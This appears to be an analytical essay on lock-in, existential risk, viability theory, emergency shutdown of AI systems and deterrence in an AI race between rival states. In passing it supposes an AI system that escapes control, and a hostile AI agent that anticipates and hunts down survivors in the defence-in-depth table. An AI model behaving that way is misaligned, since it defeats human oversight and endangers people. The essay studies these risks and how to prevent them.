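Lock-in is a lasting arrangement that the people living under it can no longer change. MacAskill finds the term awkward because a ruler who could change a regime but never will has the same effect as one who can't. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, last for a large part of civilisation's future, and predictably make that future better or worse.

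One objection is that no regime has proved permanent so far. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass within a few years of Mary's death. MacAskill answers that regimes have fallen for particular reasons, which technology could remove: rulers die, their successors disagree with them, subjects rebel, inventions upset the balance of power and foreign rivals invade.

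MacAskill's main mechanism relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robotic police and soldiers, and store copies of it in several places. If later versions might have drifted from their purpose, the government could restart the original and have it check them. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

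A regime would not need all of this at the start. It might first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To illustrate with invented numbers, a regime with a 20 per cent chance of falling in each period has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, and it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 20 per cent but halves each period, the regime has about a 65 per cent chance of never falling. So the argument depends less on how secure a regime is at first than on whether each period of security makes the next one safer.

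MacAskill expects the range of possible values of the future to narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate is a personal judgement that assumes AGI will arrive and obey whoever controls it, and it could be much too high or much too low.

Lock-in also tempts people with good intentions. MacAskill notes that leaving a society's values open might seem reckless to someone who fears a later fascist takeover. An AGI that enforced free elections would protect people's power to correct most mistakes, but would make any mistake in its own instructions permanent.

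### Keeping a system within acceptable limits

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin and others, offers a way to state an aim without referring to the old state. Someone first specifies which states are acceptable. The viability kernel is the set of all starting states from which at least one course of action would keep the system acceptable indefinitely. The system may keep changing within these limits and never has to return to a particular state.

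Consider the equation for an unstable system with a limited corrector, now with a range of acceptable states added:

dx/dt = ax + u, with u between −1 and 1 and acceptable x between −5 and 5

Here x is still the deviation and u the correction, but a is now the divergence rate. If a is positive, even the strongest correction can hold only deviations of up to 1/a, so the kernel runs from −1/a to 1/a. If a is negative, deviations shrink without correction and the whole acceptable range is safe.

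| a | Safe with no action | Safe with the right action | Time from x = 3 to x = 5 under the strongest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 | never gets there |
| 0.5 | only exactly 0 | −2 to 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | only exactly 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.3 |

When a is 0.5, a system at x = 3 is in an acceptable state but can no longer stay in one. An inspector who checked only current conditions would report no problem. Gradual disempowerment would be similar if people remained prosperous after losing the means to protect their prosperity.

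People can sometimes change a as well as push against x. Suppose a reform takes 2 units of time and then changes a permanently from 0.5 to −0.5. If people apply the strongest correction until then, a system that starts within about 3.1 of zero will be inside the limits when the reform takes effect, and it will need no correction afterwards. Without the reform, the system would have to start within 2 of zero to stay inside the limits, and people would have to keep correcting it forever.

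### Safety with and without management

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) uses this difference to classify the states of any system that people can influence into regions. A follow-up paper, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, expresses these regions in terms of viability kernels so that computers can map them.

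Heitzig and colleagues give the example of a fairground ride shaped like a pendulum, whose passengers get sick if it swings too fast. When the ride hangs straight down, it stays safe with the engine off. They call such a region a shelter, and engineers call this property static stability. The engine can also hold the ride at an angle, which is more exciting. If the engine fails there, the ride swings too fast, but while the engine works, the operator can lower everyone gently to the bottom. This region is a glade, meaning that people can reach a shelter from it without passing through an unacceptable state.

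With repeated small corrections, the engine can even balance the ride almost upside down. The passengers are fine as long as the engine keeps working, but they can reach the shelter only through a sickening swing. Heitzig and colleagues call this a lake. In a backwater, management can keep conditions acceptable but cannot reach a shelter. Their example is a "machine world" in which people have changed ecosystems so much that they can never stop controlling nature in every detail. When a is fixed at 0.5, the equation has no shelter, so the region between −2 and 2 is also a backwater.

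Another of their models concerns a dirty and a clean technology that each get cheaper as firms produce more of them. Without intervention, whichever has the lead takes over the market. If the clean technology is only slightly behind, a temporary subsidy lets it overtake, and the government can then stop paying. If it is too far behind, the same subsidy never succeeds. Some states in between are already unacceptable, but the government can still reach the shelter from them if it acts quickly. If it waits, reaching the shelter may become impossible.

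Heitzig and colleagues name five dilemmas that can arise before anyone starts to calculate the best policy.

| Dilemma | The choice | Their possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Glade | stay somewhere better but unsafe, or move to safety | adapting to climate change, or cutting emissions |
| Lake | keep conditions acceptable by constant effort, or pass through a bad period to lasting safety | a move to carbon-free energy that temporarily makes poorer countries worse off |
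| Port | keep more options, or take a better state with no way back | clearing land for industrial farming |
| Harbour | avoid any bad period, or accept one to reach somewhere better | very costly settlement of other planets |
| Dock | stay safe throughout, or take a risk to reach a better safe state | genetically engineered food on a global scale |

They consider the lake dilemma particularly nasty. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might hold temperatures down at less cost in the short term than cutting emissions. But if a war or a technical failure interrupted it, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly. A society that relied on constant AI monitoring to prevent engineered epidemics could face a similar choice if the alternative was a long, expensive effort to make its cities and hospitals safe without monitoring.

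The classification improves on recovery as an aim because it distinguishes a society that is safe by itself from one that is safe only while somebody works to keep it so. It doesn't settle what counts as acceptable. The country under the generals may be in a shelter if the limits cover only food, health and order, but it is outside the limits if they include being able to remove the government. Heitzig and colleagues concede that real limits are vaguer than those in their models, most of which have only two variables.

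They also picture humanity as one boat, with everyone rowing together. In a real transition, some people choose the course and others may suffer most of the harm. Those who decide to leave a lake may be rich enough to get through the bad years comfortably. A society's later return to acceptable conditions would not bring back the people who died in the meantime, so the choice to leave depends on which losses the bad years would bring and whether anything could repair them.

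## Harms from which there is no recovery

Every method of recovery depends on some people surviving with the power to carry it out. After extinction nobody is left, and after a permanent loss of control the survivors can't change their situation. This is the most serious objection to making recovery the aim of a transition, because no amount of preparation for the aftermath would help in either case.

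In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom distinguished endurable risks from terminal ones. People can eventually recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal one destroys its victims or cripples them for good. Death is terminal for one person, genocide for a people, and an existential risk for humanity as a whole. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable for humanity but terminal for the millions it killed, and Bostrom stresses that calling a disaster endurable doesn't make it acceptable.

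*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes biological survival from the capacity to run a civilisation and from people's power over their own future. A few thousand survivors in a ruined world would have lost both that capacity and that power. A comfortable population with no influence over the machines that run its economy would have lost only its power over its future. Either group might recover what it had lost, so only extinction rules out recovery by definition.

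### Learning without a second attempt

Wildavsky's preference for learning from error and the revisions to the ozone treaty both depend on having another attempt. Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, so people have to foresee new dangers and act before the first disaster.

People can still learn from smaller disasters and near misses. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes a near miss during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain thought the charges were real and ordered his crew to fire the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the flotilla's other submarines, the agreement of these two officers would have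 been enough, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on this one and talked the captain out of it. Ord thinks firing the torpedo would probably have led to a full-scale nuclear war, though he guesses that humanity would have survived even that.

People can learn from a near miss only if they know it happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans did not know that a Soviet submarine they were trying to force to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo. People can also learn the wrong lesson, as NASA did when shuttles kept returning safely after foam strikes and it came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the crew.

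A long record of survival is better evidence, but only about dangers that were present throughout it. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases. If these had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. At 0.1 per cent it would have been about 14 per cent, so Ord puts the natural risk below roughly 0.1 per cent per century. Nuclear weapons have existed for only eight decades, and humanity would have had a 43 per cent chance of surviving that long even if they carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction per decade.

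*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that even the longer record leads people to systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen, because nobody would be alive to look back on one. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that this biases the evidence. On either view, the record is uninformative about a technology that is only a few years old.

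Trial and error fails against these harms, but prevention may fail too. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), writes that few institutions can consistently get their precautions right the first time. Governments that attempt prevention badly may use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He thinks this could easily increase existential risk.

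### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. "Resilience" here has a narrower meaning than any in ecology or engineering, since it covers only humanity's recovery as a species.

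They classify dangers by how each one could get through the three layers.

| Danger | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | terrorists release it | it spreads in many steps | people carry it with them |
| Asteroid strike | naturally | it is global almost at once | crops fail for years |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | by accident | a few people can launch many weapons | a nuclear winter ruins harvests |
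| Hostile AI agent | nobody foresaw the danger | its abilities jump suddenly | it looks for survivors |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then write the probability of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that a catastrophe starts, g is the probability that it becomes global if it has started, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction if it has become global. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05,

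p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three numbers halves p to one in two thousand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare proportional reductions. Cutting each number by one percentage point would have unequal effects, since p would fall by 10 per cent if the cut came from c, by 5 per cent if it came from g and by 20 per cent if it came from e.

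Which number is easiest to halve depends on the danger. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 1 and hard to reduce. Money is better spent on detecting and deflecting asteroids, or on ways to grow food after an impact. Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, a large enough budget should cover all of them, because the cheapest improvements to each layer eventually run out.

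Recovery therefore has a real but limited role even against extinction. If only extinctions count, halving e is worth as much as halving c. But halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction, and halving e doesn't help those victims. Some dangers also defeat the last layer. People on isolated islands or in stocked shelters might survive a pandemic, but a hostile agent could anticipate their plans.

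Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include a slow route to extinction, in which a society might move to a structure that prevents it from adapting, then die out hundreds or thousands of years later when circumstances change. In that case the loss of adaptive capacity would be the catastrophe, even if nobody died when it happened.

### When one cause weakens every layer

The three numbers can be multiplied even if the layers don't fail independently, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But anyone who estimates each layer separately, under average conditions, can badly underestimate the risk.

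Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war between major powers. The war would make accidents and attacks more likely, stop governments from cooperating on a response, and destroy food stocks and hospitals.

| | Peace (80% likely) | War (20% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe starts | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| It becomes global | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| It kills everyone | 1% | 21% | 5% |
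| All three happen | 0.005% | 3.78% | 0.76% |

The averages in the first three rows are the earlier values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1 per cent. The true risk is 0.76 per cent, more than seven times as high, because the layers tend to fail together. The formula gives the same answer when applied correctly. If a catastrophe has started, a war is probably under way, so g should be 0.4. If the catastrophe has become global, war is more likely still, and e should be 0.19. Multiplying 0.1, 0.4 and 0.19 gives 0.0076, or 0.76 per cent.

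In this example, halving the chance of war would reduce the risk of extinction about as much as halving one of the three numbers for every danger at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call causes like war risk factors. They leave open whether reducing these factors does more good than working on particular dangers.

One event can disable a defence against another, as happened in the deadliest accident in aviation. A terrorist attack at one airport forced aircraft to divert to a second, which became so congested that they could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two of them collided on the runway.

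A defence can also weaken gradually, without any single event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of growing specialisation and interdependence between countries, which is close to Manheim's fragile world hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's similar suggestion that many separate harms from AI could wear down a society's resilience until one more event causes an irreversible collapse. Before the collapse, the society would have seemed to recover successfully from each harm.

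The layers can also interfere with one another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues didn't model such effects, so their advice to spread spending across the layers is a starting point and doesn't determine how much to spend on each.

### Why surviving each shock is not enough

A small risk adds up if people keep taking it. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent in each decade, the chance of surviving n decades is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90 per cent over a century and 37 per cent over a thousand years.

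| Risk of extinction per decade | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, then falling by a tenth each decade | 94% | 90% | 90% |

Over 10,000 years, a society that starts with a 1 per cent risk and keeps reducing it does better than one that starts with a 0.1 per cent risk and never improves. A society that recovers fully from every disaster but faces the same risk afterwards is still likely to die out eventually.

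Ord's answer is to aim for what he calls existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, which quotes his book at length, describes two parts of the task, getting through the immediate dangers and then building lasting safeguards against later ones. Ord compares the total risk over humanity's future to a budget that nobody can renew, so each generation has to leave most of it for the next.

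Ord thinks a constant effort might be enough to keep reducing risk forever, because some of its results last. An institution that investigates dangers this century can go on doing so in the next. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. *What is existential security?* adds that the risk need not fall forever if it is already tiny. At a constant one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 per cent.

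The argument for existential security is an argument for stability, specifically for keeping the level of risk steadily low. Institutions, technologies and ways of life can all change, and Ord expects humans themselves to change unless they go to great lengths to prevent it. The aim therefore differs from preserving the present state, and achieving it requires more than recovery.

Bostrom's 2013 paper uses a rocket to explain the difference between a sustainable state and a sustainable path. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or travel through space for a long time, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. The crew could stay up longer by burning fuel more slowly and hovering, but the rocket would crash when the tank was empty. They do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable path instead of trying to make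 its present condition last.

The analogy assumes that humanity has already left the launch pad. Someone who thinks people could still live safely with roughly today's technology would see less reason to hurry. Bostrom would regard staying at that level forever as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential. That is a judgement about what makes the future valuable, and people content with a modest but lasting civilisation can reject it.

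Ord doesn't recommend trying to slow technology down either, but for the practical reason that if one country held back, others could go ahead and create a similar risk. He would rather improve collective decisions, including through institutions that help countries cooperate.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Better institutions might need far more power than any have today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would protect a civilisation that drew a black ball from his urn of inventions. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its most serious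 problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Making a nuclear bomb requires material that is rare and difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one from common materials. Secrecy would eventually fail, because other scientists would rediscover the method. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and persuading half to change their minds would leave 4,000. Recovery would not solve the problem either, because people would still know how to destroy the cities they rebuilt.

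Bostrom considers several partial remedies and finds that a general defence would need two new capacities. States would need preventive policing that could intercept almost anyone who began preparing mass destruction. The world would also need global governance that could make states cooperate even when their vital interests were at stake. To illustrate such policing, he describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

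Waiting until the danger is visible might be too late, because a surveillance system of this kind would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

Such control could itself become permanent and wrong. Bostrom notes that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured that government, it might forbid anyone to try an alternative. This lock-in could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's broader definition. Ord's budget should therefore include the risk that safeguards become tyrannical, along with the dangers they are meant to prevent.

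The comparison depends partly on what "devastation" means. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. A disaster that killed 15 per cent would mean more than a billion deaths, but humanity could probably recover from it. Suppose a surveillance state removed a 20 per cent chance of such a disaster but created a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who mainly wants to protect people now alive might accept the trade, while someone who gives most weight to later generations might refuse it because those generations could not recover from the tyranny.

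Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, but he mostly leaves aside the reasons against them and gives no overall verdict. He also suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. He argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that universal surveillance would probably do more harm than good, and certainly would if there were no new ways to constrain states. Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could reduce the danger of a pandemic without such surveillance.

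*Democratising Risk* criticises an approach to existential risk in which an overwhelming duty to avoid catastrophe can justify exceptional actions. By Bostrom's 2013 calculation, if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. With so much at stake, even a tiny, uncertain reduction in risk can seem to justify a drastic measure. But the same reasoning also magnifies the harm if whoever takes that measure makes a permanent mistake.

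Bostrom suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better protection for whistle-blowers. These would cover only some of the possible dangers, but people could repeal them if they turned out to be mistakes.

### Being able to live through a shutdown

In some emergencies, people could prevent a permanent harm only by damaging things they depend on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the ability to shut down dangerous AI systems quickly. If hospitals, shops and power companies rely on the same computers and networks, a wide shutdown could put many lives at risk.

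In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what society would need in order to carry out a shutdown. The paper covers cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A response and recovery plan helps only if people can still regain control, so Gruetzemacher recommends taking security measures in advance to keep this possible in more cases. Gruetzemacher also recommends making society resilient to the shutdown itself, with priority for food, medicine and power, because leaders who know that people can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is necessary.

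Suppose a government suspects that an AI system has escaped control. If the suspicion is right and the government does nothing, the damage will be 1,000 units. A shutdown would prevent this but cause 200 units of damage itself, whether or not the suspicion was right. Judging by expected damage alone, the government should act only if it is more than 20 per cent sure. If food stocks and backup power reduced the damage from a shutdown to 50 units, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent.

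The aims of recovery and prevention support each other here. Food in people's kitchens and generators in hospitals help a society recover, and they also give a government time to stop a harm from which nobody could recover. They preserve essential functions, which makes it easier to interrupt everything else.

A shutdown helps only if someone notices the problem in time, but Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification. Making a shutdown less damaging also makes false alarms more likely, since the government in the example would then act on much weaker evidence. A ruler could even use a false alarm to silence opponents. Gruetzemacher partly addresses this by saying that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off future options.

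Gruetzemacher also says these measures are politically easier than slowing AI development, but adds that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. And if a system had spread across borders, no country could contain a major incident without getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

A shutdown will probably do more harm as a transition proceeds, unless people work to limit that harm. Gruetzemacher counts long overdependence on AI as one way to lose control, because people may lose the skills to manage without it or become unable to agree to switch it off. If that dependence raised the harm from a shutdown in the example from 50 to 500, the government would have to be 50 per cent sure before acting. Officials could track the change by having a hospital or a food depot work without AI for a day each year.

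## Stability between rival states during a race for powerful AI

A government that shuts down a dangerous AI system, or holds back from building one, may come to be dominated by rivals that carry on. But if it builds the system, rivals that fear being dominated themselves may attack before it finishes. Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival state gains by striking first or by racing into a crisis.

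Fear alone can upset stability between rival states. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he expects the other to. Nuclear strategists looked for a way to remove this reason to strike first.

### Forces that survive a first strike

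Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that a country deters an attack only with the weapons it could still use afterwards, which he called its capability to strike second. He was disputing the view, held by many Western writers in the 1950s, that major war had become almost impossible because both sides had nuclear weapons. A journalist had written that ten American bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood in ten separate, heavily protected shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

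To illustrate the effect of dispersal, suppose a country has 100 bombers, and each of its rival's missiles has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying every bomber at the base it targets.

| | 5 bases, 20 missiles | 20 bases, 20 missiles | 20 bases, 80 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles per base | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a given base survives | 0.16% | 20% | 0.16% |
| Bombers left on average | 0.16 | 20 | 0.16 |
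| Chance that at least one base survives | 0.8% | 99% | 3% |

With five bases, both sides have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The rival could disarm the country by attacking, and the country would lose its bombers unless it used them first. If the same bombers were spread across 20 bases, about 20 of them would survive to retaliate, and neither side would gain much by striking first. But the rival can undo this by building 60 more missiles. Wohlstetter thought dispersal would work only for a while, because an extra missile costs the attacker much less than an extra base costs the defender.

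Wohlstetter listed six requirements for deterrence, and surviving the attack was only one of them. The force also had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, leaders had to be able to decide to retaliate and send the order, and the weapons had to reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets. He therefore expected deterrence to need constant work.

The American general Glenn Kent later studied whether the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack with shelters, warning systems and air and missile defences. Kent wrote in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the Soviet Union could overcome any such investment by spending less on a larger attack. American policy shifted towards ensuring that enough weapons would survive an attack. Nuclear stability thus came to depend on the resilience of each side's forces, while its cities remained exposed.

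### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It applies to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems to be leading to either outcome. A rival could begin by secretly degrading the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks and finally destroy data centres. If every state expects sabotage, none should attempt to dominate the others.

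MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a set of proposals to make sabotage less dangerous. States would discuss which activities they consider intolerable, agree on escalation steps, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of attacking a project before it succeeds. A submarine that nobody can find makes nuclear deterrence more stable, because its owner has no need to fire first, but under MAIM a data centre that nobody can find or damage would alarm rivals. Stability therefore depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work, according to *AI Governance to Avoid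 Extinction* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether the threat would work

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would be searching the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

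Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and agreed steps of escalation would at least give them options short of war. They also think sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains.

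Proponents of MAIM deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison gives only limited support to their case, because everyone would notice a failed power grid and only the response would be uncertain. With AI, a government may also be unsure whether the event it fears has happened. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists the clear red line of a nuclear attack among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence.

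The RAND critics also argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives up voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well carry on. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 units to a state, trying to win uses up 10, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the programme, racing still has an expected value of 100 × 0.5 − 10 = 40 units. Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it worked more than 90 per cent of the time. But if racing also brings a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the state would lose 1,000 units, its expected value falls to −10. In this example, the state is deterred only when the risk of war is added to the risk of sabotage, and the critics object to that risk of war.

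Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Protecting a project against sabotage would take money and effort away from research. A state that fortified its laboratories and refused inspections would also reveal its intentions.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that, if China expects this, its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. These are personal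 judgements, but they show how a plausible argument with several steps can still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, relies on restraint and resilience instead of threats to attack AI projects. It has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
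- **Intelligence and awareness.** Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress, watch for misuse and loss of control, and develop ways to trace attacks to their source.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it never fell far enough behind to consider something desperate.
- **Broad resilience.** It would disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the wider society to keep working through disruption.

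Mazarr argues that MAIM is based on a backwards reading of the Cold War, because peace came from each side's assured ability to retaliate, not from a standing threat to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a similar lesson in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy centres on making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's new AI-based weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

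However, the nuclear comparison only partly fits Mazarr's dispersed data centres. A hidden submarine protects its owner's ability to retaliate. A hidden data centre might also do this by running a country's defences after an attack, but it could instead be training the system that the country's rival fears. The promise of restraint and the intelligence work therefore have to reassure the rival about facilities that the resilience programme makes harder to inspect.

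### Whether powerful AI is arriving gradually

Resilient Equilibrium depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields and probably through several technical approaches. No state could then dominate the rest through a single breakthrough. The main danger would be a series of separate attacks and accidents, which resilience can reduce. Lawfare supports part of this view by arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward, since rivals copy new technology quickly.

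The state of AI in December 2026 supports the forecast of uneven progress. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but their use in ordinary workplaces has grown gradually. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so neither country has an overwhelming lead in public models.

The evidence for gradual progress is weaker. Mathematics changed greatly within a few months. AI also writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing share of their research, which is a step towards the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. If automation made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present rate. The leading companies also have stronger models than they have released, so a rival that watches only public products may underestimate how far behind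 it is.

Even fast AI progress leaves nuclear deterrence some protection if it is uneven across military tasks. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to stop it from launching when it saw the attack coming and destroy all its submarines within minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. A breakthrough in only one of these tasks would not be enough. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand. He also argues that the defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or deliver weapons without missiles. But a state with a large lead only in cyberattacks might still do enormous damage without disarming its rival.

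The consequences for both strategies depend on how much time passes between a rival noticing that another state is pulling ahead and that state gaining a decisive lead.

| Time available | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | rivals probably act too late | only defences already in place help |
| Months to a few years | rivals can act if their intelligence is good | states can strengthen some defences but not replace whole forces |
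| No decisive lead ever appears | rivals have little reason for sabotage | the strategy works as intended |

A sudden arrival of superintelligence would not necessarily vindicate MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, but one of their critics thinks it could take only days or weeks.

If Mazarr's forecast of gradual change is wrong, the promise of restraint is the weakest part of his strategy, because nobody could enforce it against a state with a decisive lead. Continued investment would be hard to distinguish from an attempt to win. Resilience would still be useful, but only if states built it in advance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear forces mainly give a state time to build better ones, and that a state without comparable AI could not do so fast enough. Suppose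 a country needs eight years to replace its submarines and a rival will learn to track the old ones in three. Even if the country starts building now, it will be exposed for five years. A government that doubts the gradual forecast should therefore start by protecting its ability to retaliate, without waiting for proof of a breakthrough.

In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives gives states more time to misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that racing makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. If both are right, Mazarr's strategy depends most on good intelligence about rivals when progress seems reassuringly slow.

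### Protection that alarms a rival

Strategic stability is a relation between rivals, and it can last while almost everything else in the world changes. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Its rivals can grow richer or develop better tanks without making an invasion safe. This stability also protects the Kim family's dictatorship.

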